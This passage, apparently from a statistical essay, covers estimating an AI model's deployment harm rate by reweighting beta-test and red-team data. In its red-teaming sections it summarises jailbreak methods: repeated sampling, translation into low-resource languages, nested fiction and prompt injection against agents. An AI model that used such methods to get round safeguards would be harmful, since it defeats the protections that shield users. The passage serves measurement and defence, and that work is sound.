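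Covid-19 surveys in the United States are a more extreme case. *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* (2021), an Oxford Sparks article, reports that in May 2021 a survey with 250,000 responses a week overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points, and another with 75,000 responses overestimated it by 14. A random sample of about nine people would typically be off by 17 points. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) calls the surveys' errors an example of the "Big Data Paradox", in which a larger sample narrows the confidence interval but magnifies the impact of the bias.

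*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the larger survey's team, agrees that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size does not guarantee accuracy, but argues that no single number can sum up a survey's suitability for every purpose. It also points out that surveys have sources of error other than who responds. Weighting for selection would not correct those errors.

Two estimates can have the same mean squared error but different interval coverage. For a covariate with F = 3.25 whose bias is exactly at the break-even point, adjusting and not adjusting give the same mean squared error, but the 95% interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time with the adjustment and only 68% of the time without it. A developer who needs a trustworthy interval, not just a good single estimate, therefore has reason to include some covariates that fail the break-even test.

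The opposing argument is that the rule already accounts for sample size, since more covariates become worth including as a test grows. The vaccine surveys were so large that almost any covariate that reduced their bias would have removed more error than it added, but this isn't true of a beta test with 86 harmful conversations. A long list of covariates can also omit the important ones. Even the best method that Mercer and colleagues tried removed only about 30% of the original bias.

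#### Bias of unknown size

The rule requires the developer to know B, which is usually unknown. Comparing the estimates with and without the covariate can't reliably show whether B exceeds the break-even point. When the covariate is irrelevant, the gap between the two estimates has a variance of (F − 1)v. A bias at the break-even point is therefore exactly one standard error of the gap, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

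Little and Vartivarian tested an automatic version of this solution, which estimates the mean squared errors of the weighted and unweighted averages from the sample and uses the average with the lower estimate. When the covariate predicted response but not the outcome, this method's error was 1.41, compared with 1.07 for never weighting and 1.66 for always weighting, so it avoided only about half of the error that weighting added.

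This happens because the procedure chooses the weighted average when it is far from the unweighted one. If the covariate is irrelevant, those are the samples in which weighting adds the most error. In that case, with large samples, the procedure chooses the weighted average about 16% of the time, but those samples account for about 57% of the squared error that always weighting would add. Even so, Little and Vartivarian found that over all their simulations the procedure did better than always weighting or never weighting.

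A developer can instead ask how large the bias could plausibly be. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) proves that the bias from leaving a variable out of the weights depends only on the weights with and without it and on the individual treatment effects. For a harm rate, the developer can put guesses into the earlier formula for topic bias. For example, an omitted yes/no covariate might have an 80-to-20 shift and be unrelated to the other covariates. The true rate could then be twice an estimate of 0.29% only if the two groups' harm rates differed by about 0.48 percentage points. People who know the product can judge whether a difference that large is likely, even if they can't say what the actual difference is.

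#### Choosing covariates after seeing the results

A developer who picks covariates by looking at the harm data can't trust the usual confidence interval, because its formula assumes that the covariates were fixed in advance. If the developer applies Little and Vartivarian's procedure to a covariate with F = 3.25 and a bias at the break-even point, the 95% interval around whichever estimate the procedure picks contains the true rate only about 76% of the time. Adjusting for every covariate avoids this problem because the developer doesn't use the harm data to choose among them.

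Writing down a short list of covariates before the test also avoids this problem. Miratrix and colleagues recommend either planning before the analysis or splitting the sample. With a split, the developer would choose covariates on one half of the test and estimate the rate on the other. Splitting leaves only about 43 harmful conversations for each step of the running example, so a list made in advance is better when harms are rare. The developer could base the list on an earlier model's failures, which would leave all of the new test for estimating the rate.

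#### When underestimates are worse

Mean squared error penalizes an estimate 0.1 points too low as much as one 0.1 points too high, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may consider the low estimate worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, argue that underestimates in particular pose safety risks because they give developers "a false sense of security". They forecast the highest probability that any single query in a large deployment would produce harmful output, and counted underestimates separately. Their main method underestimated it 34% of the time, and a simpler one did so 72% of the time.

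Leaving out a covariate can make the estimated harm rate too low, for example if the beta test has too few of the users who run into trouble. A developer who suspects that the test is too mild therefore has a reason to include covariates. When the test produces harm more often than deployment would, as in the running example, leaving a covariate out is more likely to make the estimate too high.

Adding covariates can cause underestimates. When the weighting uses topic and five irrelevant covariates, about three of the 10,000 test conversations represent a third of the traffic, and there is a 97% chance that none of them is harmful. A developer runs the test only once and will probably get an estimate that is too low.

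A cautious developer could report the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. This makes precision more valuable, since a noisier estimate has a higher upper limit. In the running example, the limit would average about 0.37% after adjusting for topic alone and 0.78% after also adjusting for three irrelevant covariates, almost as high as the raw rate of 0.86%.

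## Are there ways to adjust at a lower price?

A developer can adjust partly for a covariate, match fewer features of the traffic, or estimate the harm rate only for the traffic that the test covers well. Each option gives lower variance than full adjustment but introduces some bias or requires an extra assumption.

### Capping the largest weights

The simplest method is to cap the largest weights, called truncation or trimming. In the account-type example, developer accounts make up 80% of the test and 20% of the traffic, so their conversations have a weight of 0.25 and all others have a weight of 4. Capping the larger weight at 2, then rescaling so that the weights average 1, gives weights of 0.42 and 3.33 and lowers F from 3.25 to 2.36. Developer accounts then make up a third of the weighted test, compared with a fifth of the traffic, which leaves about 13 of the original 60 percentage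 points of mismatch and 22% of the bias.

Without the rescaling, the cap would halve the contribution of accounts that produce 80% of the traffic, and an estimate of 0.29% would fall to about 0.17%.

If a cap leaves a fraction λ of the bias B, the multiplier becomes 1 + (1 − λ)²(F − 1), and the total error is

mean squared error = λ²B² + [1 + (1 − λ)²(F − 1)]v,

where v is the variance without the covariate. The error is smallest at λ = (F − 1)v / [B² + (F − 1)v]. When the bias is exactly at the break-even point, the best choice is to remove half of it, which here means a cap of 1. The mean squared error is then 2.1v, compared with 3.25v for either adjusting fully or not at all.

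A cap helps less when the bias is far from the break-even point. In the earlier example, leaving out account type causes a bias of 0.03 points. With 10,000 conversations, a cap of 2 then gives an error of 0.066 points, compared with 0.077 for full adjustment and 0.052 for adjusting for topic alone. The cap of 2 has the smallest error of the three only for tests of between about 29,000 and 370,000 conversations.

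Capping the account-type weights before multiplying them by the topic weights preserves the topic adjustment, whereas capping the product would undo part of it. The largest product is 6, for ordinary topics on other accounts. Capping the product at 3 would raise the weighted share of sensitive conversations from 10% to 15.6% and the estimate from 0.29% to 0.40%.

No single cap on the weights is best in every setting. In the simulations of *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (2024), which also multiplies two sets of weights, capping at the 98th percentile before multiplying gave the lowest error in one setting, and capping between the 91st and 95th percentiles after multiplying gave the lowest in another. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, which carries trial results over to another population, uses the 95th percentile and describes the choice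 as somewhat arbitrary. Other analysts limit the classifier's probabilities instead. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* gives the example of keeping them between 0.05 and 0.95, which would limit the odds to at most 19.

The cap on the weights should rise as the test grows, because the variance shrinks but the bias from a fixed cap doesn't. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) bounds that bias by multiplying the weight removed from each observation by that observation's influence on the estimate, then averaging the products. It treats the bias as negligible in large samples if the cap keeps rising. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) proposes using the data to choose the cap. The analyst starts with a low cap, raises it step by step, and compares neighbouring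 estimates to check that they remain stable.

When harms are rare, the estimate's stability is a weak guide to its reliability. With three irrelevant covariates in the adjustment, the most heavily weighted conversations will probably all be harmless. Loosening the cap on the weights would then change the estimate little, even though the estimate would be very unreliable.

Capping the weights can also remove bias if an extreme weight was a mistake. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, found that misspecified logistic regressions increased both bias and standard errors. A cap limits the error in the estimate when a classifier's probabilities are wrong near 0 or 1.

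### Matching averages instead of cells

Weighting by cells reproduces every combination of covariate values in the traffic. Balancing weights reproduce only chosen averages, such as the share of developer accounts and the share of desktop users. Of all the weights that do so, the method picks the least spread out. Chattopadhyay, Cohn and Zubizarreta (2022), in *One-step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates*, find weights that sum to one and

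minimise Σ w_i² subject to |Σ w_i B_k(x_i) − target average of B_k| ≤ δ_k for every k.

Each B_k is a feature to match, and δ_k is the largest mismatch the analyst will tolerate. The weights are squared because the variance is proportional to the sum of their squares when every outcome is equally noisy. On sensitive topics the noise is about 20 times as large as on others, so a developer should match the averages separately within each topic. The method needs only one figure per feature from the traffic.

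The table shows the variance multiplier for two sets of covariates that are independent and unrelated to harm, in a large test.

| Weights | Three covariates, each 80% of test and 20% of traffic | Ten covariates, each 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Full cells | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Entropy balancing | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Smallest squared weights, none negative | 23.8 | 3.2 |
| Same, with each share within 10 points of its target | 9.5 | 1.4 |
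| Smallest squared weights, negative ones allowed | 7.8 | 2.7 |

Entropy balancing minimises Σ w_i log w_i instead of the sum of squared weights. Here it gives no lower variance than ordinary cell weighting, because its weights are products of one factor per covariate, and those products equal the cell weights when the covariates are independent.

Allowing negative weights reduces variance much more, but it means a harmful response can lower the estimated harm rate. In the three-covariate case, this happens in conversations with all three over-represented features, which have a weight of −1.25. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that some versions of their method are equivalent to linear regression, and the multiplier of 7.8 is the one derived earlier for an additive outcome model. The lower variance comes from extrapolation. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*,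 warn that regression can hide high variance by extrapolating and "merely trades high variance for high bias".

Allowing a tolerance is a more transparent way to reduce the multiplier. Accepting 30% developer accounts instead of 20%, with the same tolerance for the other two covariates, cuts the multiplier from 23.8 to 9.5 and leaves a sixth of each covariate's bias. For the ten mildly shifted covariates, the same tolerance leaves half of each one's bias.

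Matching averages removes all the bias if the covariates' effects on the harm rate are additive, but may remove none of it if they aren't. In the earlier example, sensitive topics and languages other than English coincided more often in the traffic than in the test, but every average already matched, so balancing would change nothing. The developer would also have to match the share of conversations with both features.

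In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' simulations of randomised trials, one-step weights reduced the root mean squared error by 86% on average compared with weights from logistic regressions. With the correct covariates, the error fell from 4.75 to 0.54 in the simplest setting. The covariates in that setting explained about 98% of the variation in the outcome, so matching their averages removed nearly all the noise. A developer is unlikely to see a similar reduction, because topic explains only about 1% of the variation in harm.

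In *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025) tested balancing within a tolerance in 72 simulated settings, each with treated and untreated people from a single population. The method tended to have the lowest error when the treatment's effect varied little from person to person, and the highest when the effect varied more and the treated and untreated groups overlapped little.

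### Letting the data choose the covariates

A developer with many covariates might use an algorithm to drop the ones that don't matter. Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects*, do this by reducing all the covariates to one number, each person's predicted benefit from the treatment. They estimate the probability of being in the study from that number alone, so the weights ignore differences between people with the same predicted benefit. They call the estimator "collaborative" because the model of the effect determines what the model of participation has to adjust for.

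The idea also works for a harm rate if predicted harm replaces predicted benefit. The deployment rate is Σ p_T(x)h(x), so conversations with the same harm rate can share a weight. A perfect harm model for the running example would give only two predictions, 2% and 0.1%. Weighting on those predictions is the same as weighting on topic, so the three irrelevant covariates would add no variance.

Rudolph and colleagues tested the estimator in four simulated settings. With 10,000 observations, its estimated variance was 0.23, 0.43, 0.78 and 2.08 times that of the standard doubly robust estimator. Its variance was higher in the last setting because people with noisy outcomes were over-represented in the study, and the standard estimator's full weights reduced their influence. This cause of higher variance can't arise for a harm rate if the harm model is right, because the noise variance, h(1 −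 h), depends only on h.

The harm model will probably be wrong, though. The collaborative estimator isn't doubly robust and needs an accurate model of the effect, which here means the harm model. The beta test has only 86 harmful conversations for fitting that model. If developer accounts have a harm rate 0.05 points higher than other accounts on every topic, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.1 points, so the model could easily miss the difference or get its direction wrong.

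Deng, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Group LASSO Variable Selection Method for Treatment Effect Generalization*, choose covariates with a LASSO, a penalised regression that shrinks coefficients and sets the weakest to zero. Their version fits models of the outcome and of selection together, and either keeps or drops both a covariate's influence on the treatment effect and its influence on selection. This helps to retain covariates that modify the effect only weakly but differ a lot between the populations. Shrinkage biases the estimate, so Deng and colleagues recommend refitting an ordinary regression with the selected covariates.

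The choice of which interactions to include matters because unnecessary ones can add error. In a simulation with one covariate whose average differed by one standard deviation between trial and target, including an unnecessary interaction with treatment nearly doubled the mean squared error. This matches the formula for an additive model, which gives a multiplier of 1 + 1² = 2.

The gains from Deng and colleagues' method were smaller. They simulated trials of 600 people with 8 or 15 covariates. The method found 57% to 95% of the true effect modifiers and correctly excluded 68% to 78% of the other covariates. After refitting, its mean squared error was between 0.023 and 0.052, compared with 0.025 to 0.061 for a regression with every covariate. In one setting with 15 covariates and weak effect modifiers, making no adjustment had an error of 0.043, compared with 0.047 for the refitted method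 and 0.061 for the full regression. This result, from their table, contradicts their statement that making no adjustment always gave the highest error.

To estimate a harm rate, the algorithm would pair each covariate's influence on harm with its influence on selection. Weak predictors would be just as hard to find, and the usual confidence interval would again be too narrow. Both methods suit a developer with thousands of harmful conversations better than one with dozens.

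### Changing the target

When some users are nearly absent from a study, researchers often drop them from the target population too. Bonvini and colleagues point out that this changes the quantity being estimated, and that the new quantity can be hard to describe if estimated probabilities determine who is dropped. For example, "the harm rate among conversations with a classifier score below 0.95" is unclear, unlike "the harm rate among adults."

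Barnard and colleagues change the target for only some covariates. Their weights make the treated and untreated groups match each other on every covariate, but match the target population on only some. The estimated treatment effect is still right for the original target if the remaining covariates don't modify the effect.

One study applied this method to a trial in Camden, New Jersey, of intensive follow-up for patients who often use hospitals. The trial population was 84.9% non-white, while the target population, at a Midwestern health centre, was 13.6%. Matching both trial groups to the target on everything except race gave much narrower confidence intervals than the usual weights did. However, the weighted population was still about 80% non-white, so the result applies to the health centre only if race doesn't modify the effect.

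This method is for comparisons. In the earlier two-model example, role-play adds the same amount to both models' harm rates, so it only has to be equally common in both tests. If different volunteers tested each model, retargeted weights could make role-play equally common in the two tests without matching its share of the traffic. If both models answered the same prompts, it is already equally common. With a single model, there is no second test to match, so retargeting on role-play would mean not adjusting for it, which would leave the 0.08-point bias.

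### Bounds for traffic missing from the test

The alternative is to keep all the traffic in the target and admit ignorance about part of it. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, divide the target population into three parts. The unrepresented part consists of people whom the study's rules excluded. The under-represented part consists of people who could have taken part but were very unlikely to. Everyone else is well represented. For a harm rate, the division gives

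deployment rate = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of traffic in the unrepresented, under-represented and well-represented parts, and h₁, h₂ and h₃ are their harm rates. The developer estimates h₃ by weighting and tries different assumptions about the other two.

Lu and Basu applied the method to a trial of two treatments for opioid dependence. In the target population of 166,270 people, 2% were unrepresented in the trial because they were under 18 or pregnant. The researchers set the well-represented share at 90%, which left 8% under-represented. In the well-represented group, methadone raised the share of patients who completed treatment by 24.9 percentage points compared with buprenorphine. The researchers then assumed that the effect in the other two groups was between −4 and 4 times as large. Even at −4, methadone had the higher completion rate overall. That assumption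 is about as pessimistic as possible, since it implies an effect of almost −100 percentage points in those groups.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, replace the assumed multiples with strict limits. One step of their proof applies directly to a harm rate. The rate in the missing traffic must be between 0 and 100%, so

p₃h₃ ≤ deployment rate ≤ p₃h₃ + (1 − p₃).

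The gap between the limits equals the share of traffic outside the well-represented part. Suppose again that the beta test excluded teenagers, who make up 15% of the traffic, and that the harm rate among adults is 0.29%.

| Assumption about teenagers' harm rate | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% to 15.2% |
| At most 2%, the adult rate on sensitive topics | 0.25% to 0.55% |
| Between half and three times the adult rate | 0.27% to 0.38% |

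These ranges don't account for uncertainty in the adult rate. Using its confidence interval of 0.21% to 0.37% would widen the middle range to between 0.18% and 0.61%.

The strict upper limit is almost useless for rare harms. Every 1% of traffic missing from the test raises it by one percentage point, more than three times the deployment rate in the running example. In Susmann and colleagues' simulations, however, their bounds gave shorter intervals than conventional estimates when overlap was poor. They could choose how much of the population to set aside, accepting a wider gap between the bounds in exchange for a more precise estimate of the rest. For a harm rate, that exchange will seldom be worthwhile unless the developer can defend a ceiling well below 100% on the harm rate in the missing traffic.

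A ceiling is easier to debate than a weight. If the developer won't release the model unless its harm rate is below 0.5%, the teenage rate would change the decision only if it exceeded about 1.7%, nearly six times the adult rate. People who know how teenagers use chatbots can judge whether that is likely, and a small test with teenagers could check it.

### Choosing a method

A developer can tell which problem they have from how concentrated the weights are. With the three strongly shifted covariates in the balancing table, 0.8% of the test conversations carry 51% of the weight, whereas with the ten mildly shifted ones, the most heavily weighted 1.2% carry only 17%.

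When there are many weak covariates, as in the second case, balancing their averages within a tolerance is usually the best choice. Setting this up requires no harm data, so the developer can fix the list of covariates and the tolerances before the test. The collaborative estimator or a LASSO could do better if the developer has thousands of harmful conversations from an earlier model's traffic.

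Capping and balancing both work when a few weights are extreme. Capping each of the three covariates' weights at 2 before multiplying reduces the multiplier from 34.3 to 13.2 and leaves 22% of each covariate's bias. Balancing with a 10-point tolerance does slightly better, with a multiplier of 9.5 and 17% of the bias left, but only if the covariates' effects are additive. If the developer suspects they aren't, capping is safer because it still partly adjusts for combinations of covariates.

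Neither method helps with traffic that is absent from the test, such as teenagers' traffic when no teenagers took part. If age isn't among the covariates, both methods will return an estimate with a narrow interval that doesn't account for teenagers. If age is one of the averages to match, and the developer allows neither negative weights nor a large tolerance, the balancing program will find no solution. The developer then has to report a range or recruit some teenagers.

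## Can red-team results be weighted to represent ordinary traffic?

Weighting works badly when a test contains few of the kinds of conversations that dominate the traffic. Red-team tests are an extreme case because almost all of their prompts are attacks, which are rare in a chat model's traffic. A developer can still calculate the weights, but the estimate will depend on the few ordinary prompts in the test.

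### Two thousand prompts worth about a hundred

Suppose a red team sends a model 2,000 prompts, of which 1,900 are attacks and 100 (5%) are ordinary. In the target traffic, attacks make up only 0.5% of conversations. Suppose also that the model's harm rate is 20% on attacks and 0.19% on ordinary prompts. If each prompt counts as one conversation, the deployment rate is

0.5% × 20% + 99.5% × 0.19% = 0.10% + 0.19% = 0.29%,

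the same as in the running example. The raw red-team rate is 19%, about 66 times too high.

Each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 99.5%/5%, or 19.9, and each attack gets 0.5%/95%, or about 0.005. The variance multiplier is therefore F = 0.995²/0.05 + 0.005²/0.95 = 19.8, and the effective sample size is 2,000/19.8, or about 101. This is close to the number of ordinary prompts, 100, because they carry 99.5% of the weight.

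There is an 83% chance that none of those 100 prompts produces a harmful response, in which case the weighted estimate is about 0.10%. A single harmful response would raise it to about 1.1%, so no possible result is close to 0.29%.

Weighting still easily passes the break-even test, because it replaces a bias of 18.7 percentage points with a standard error of 0.43. But always reporting zero would again do better than weighting. Collecting ten times as many attacks would leave the standard error at 0.43, because nearly all of it comes from the ordinary prompts.

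Those prompts may not be very ordinary either. A red-teamer might ask a harmless question to set up an attack, or use the free access for other work. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of classifiers that block jailbreaks, counted queries only from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, because the others might not have been red-teaming at all. This makes sense for measuring resistance to attack, but it removes the prompts that weighting would rely on. To measure the classifiers' effect on ordinary users, the study used refusal rates from the first week of production traffic.

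### What the 1,900 attacks add

The attacks give a good estimate of the harm rate among attacks, 20% with a standard error of 0.9 points. Multiplying this estimate by the attacks' share of traffic gives their contribution to the deployment harm rate, and shrinks the standard error to 0.005 points. The developer can estimate the harm rate among ordinary conversations from a different source, such as a beta test. With 10,000 ordinary conversations, and no bias in how they got into the test, the standard error of the overall deployment rate would be about 0.04 points.

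The attacks are not fully independent, because each red-teamer tends to reuse the same ideas. In one public competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, or nearly 600 each (Dziemian, 2026). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. If 19 people wrote 100 attacks each and ρ is 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as large. The standard error of the harm rate among attacks rises to 3 points, but that amounts to only 0.015 points in the deployment rate.

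Estimating the attacks' share of traffic is a bigger problem. A classifier that caught every attack but also flagged 0.5% of ordinary conversations would put the share at 1.0% instead of 0.5%, doubling the attacks' estimated contribution from 0.10 to 0.20 points.

For some harms, attacks may account for nearly the whole deployment rate. Ordinary users rarely receive weapon-making instructions by accident, for example. If the developer assumes that they never do, the red-team data and the correct share of attacks in traffic are enough to estimate the rate. The ordinary prompts can't confirm this assumption, because 100 of them without a harmful response are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3% in ordinary use.

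### Hired attackers and real ones

The calculation also assumes that real attackers succeed as often as hired ones. This is the exchangeability assumption applied to attacks, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

How hired attackers are paid affects what they write. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), some crowdworkers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, starting with a given letter, and changed only the group and the letter. They earned more by finishing more tasks, so they had little reason to think about whether an attack was any good.

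*IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), used bounties to reward persistence instead. The researchers hired 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications from high-school diplomas to PhDs, to make models break rules set by a higher authority, such as an instruction to keep a PIN secret. For each model and task type, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510, so a hard task that few people solved paid more per person.

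| Model | Attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| The same model, trained to resist such attacks | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| The trained model with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

A developer could easily use the wrong column. If these rates applied to harmful requests, multiplying the 0.5% share of attacks by the 36.2% rate per task would add 0.18 percentage points to the deployment rate, while using the 1.5% rate per attempt would add less than 0.01. The rate per attempt is correct if each attempt is a separate conversation and the traffic share counts conversations. The rate per task would need a different share, based on how many people set out to attack the model and how long they kept trying.

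Workers also persisted longer on the trained model, making 52 attempts per task compared with 33 on the original. Without a bounty, a curious user might give up after two refusals, while a criminal with a script might try thousands of times.

Automated attackers have a different bias, because they learn to repeat what works. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacking model's prompts became 37% to 39% less varied over 12 rounds, as measured by text embeddings, while its success rate stayed above the starting level. Part of this drop in variety came from changes in prompt length. Still, a success rate from the last round would cover a narrower set of attacks than one from the first.

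Attack success rates also depend on which product people attack. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In a restricted coding environment, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

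A developer could in principle weight for skill, number of tries and product. That would require data on real attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. A developer with its own logs has some of this data, but only for the attacks it recognises.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Red-team rates might show which of two models is safer even if they poorly predict harm rates in deployment. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

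The published comparison between a 31% success rate for one response and an 89% rate for the best of 392 fails on coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are), while the success rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature throughout. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each try becomes much larger over 49 tries.

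Repeating a harmful request can have much of the same effect as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Llama 2 answered none of 50 unmodified requests harmfully on a single try, but answered half of them harmfully at least once in 100 tries.

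A developer can't reliably convert a best-of-N rate into a rate per try. The simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, assumes that every request has the same chance p of succeeding. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

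1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, a single try succeeds 9% of the time on average and 100 tries succeed on about 74% of requests. If every request had the same 9% chance, 100 tries would succeed on practically all of them. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Their method needs the results for each request, which a single published percentage doesn't provide.

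The number of attempts also changes how far apart two models appear. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one attempt, and 2.0% and 20.0% within 15 attempts, so the ratio falls from about 15 to 10. Rankings can also reverse, as they did when Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks. They found that an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for one that uses nested science-fiction stories. When they allowed each attack at most five responses, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, its success rate was 16%, compared with 66% for the story attack.

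Grader errors can undermine validity by creating a difference between models that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 60% for the model on which the grader misses few harmful responses but raises many false alarms, and 46% for the other, on which it misses more and raises fewer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic was counted as successful 96.0% of the time when the grader only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was useful. Many of the responses that passed the refusal check had just translated the request back into English.

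The prompts may also be less harmful than their labels suggest. In one set, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

### What a clean result can establish

Sometimes the red team finds nothing. Kaur asks how much a clean result should change a developer's mind about whether the harm rate is p or half of p. With n independent prompts, it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

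[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

The table shows how many prompts this requires. The last row uses a simpler standard, that a model with harm rate p should have less than a 5% chance of passing with no failures.

| Standard for a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
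| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to reliably detect a harm rate of 1% but not one of 0.1%, since a model with the lower rate would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses. Comparing two models takes more data. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

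Kaur also claims that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts and a p of 1%, the clean result shifts the odds about 14-fold and one failure shifts them about 7-fold. The calculation is right, but the comparison is misleading because both results favour the safer hypothesis. We would expect about five failures at a harm rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure can favour the safer hypothesis, but still describes the clean result in the abstract as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

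For people who adapt their attacks as they go, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. What matters then is how much more often the red team breaks dangerous models than acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold. If it breaks 85% of acceptable models too, the shift is only 1.5-fold. (A caption in the paper puts the difference in evidence between these two cases at two orders of magnitude. By the paper's own figures, measured in bits, it is about fivefold per campaign.)

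Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. By Kaur's reasoning, the strength of this evidence depends on how many separate campaigns looked for such a jailbreak and how often the same testers find one in a model known to have one. Willison (2026) similarly argues that 6,000 failed public attempts to attack an AI assistant do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If the attempts were independent, they would put the success rate for similar attackers below 0.05% with 95% confidence, but they would not limit the rate for other attackers.

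Suppose none of the 2,000 prompts in the red-team example had produced harm. If they were a random sample of traffic, we could be 95% confident that the harm rate was below 0.15%. But only 100 of them resemble 99.5% of the traffic, so the deployment rate could be as high as about 3%. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking test prompts to traffic, finding no harm in a test sets no upper limit on the deployment rate, because all the harm could be in conversations that the test hardly ever includes. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks.

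### Languages and settings that red-teamers miss

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that the harms red-teaming misses are concentrated in the languages and places its designers know least about. According to *STAR* (2024), most red-teaming uses English, and most red-teamers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. If nobody on the red team writes Bengali, there are no Bengali prompts to weight, so positivity fails.

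Gaikwad tested this by machine-translating 75 harmful requests into five languages and sending them to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of the 75 responses to the English requests was unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Most of the unsafe responses came from requests that included a passage of background text. Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests translated five times. But the difference doesn't depend on that assumption. Even Tagalog, with the fewest unsafe responses (5 of 75), would differ this much from English by chance only about 3% of the time.

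The size of the gap is much less certain, because another language model graded the responses, no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, and some failures may be translation errors. English also isn't always the safest language. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 4% of plain harmful requests in English, 3% in German and 8% in Bengali. With one jailbreak, the rates were 15% in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. A developer who had tested that jailbreak only in English could not have predicted the Bengali rate, or even whether the rate in a given language would be higher or lower.

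Such a gap may barely change the overall deployment rate. If a fifth of attacks were in languages the red team didn't cover, and the harm rate among those attacks was 40% instead of 20%, the deployment rate in the example would rise only from 0.29% to 0.31%. The model would still be less safe for people who use those languages, so a developer should estimate harm rates for those languages separately.

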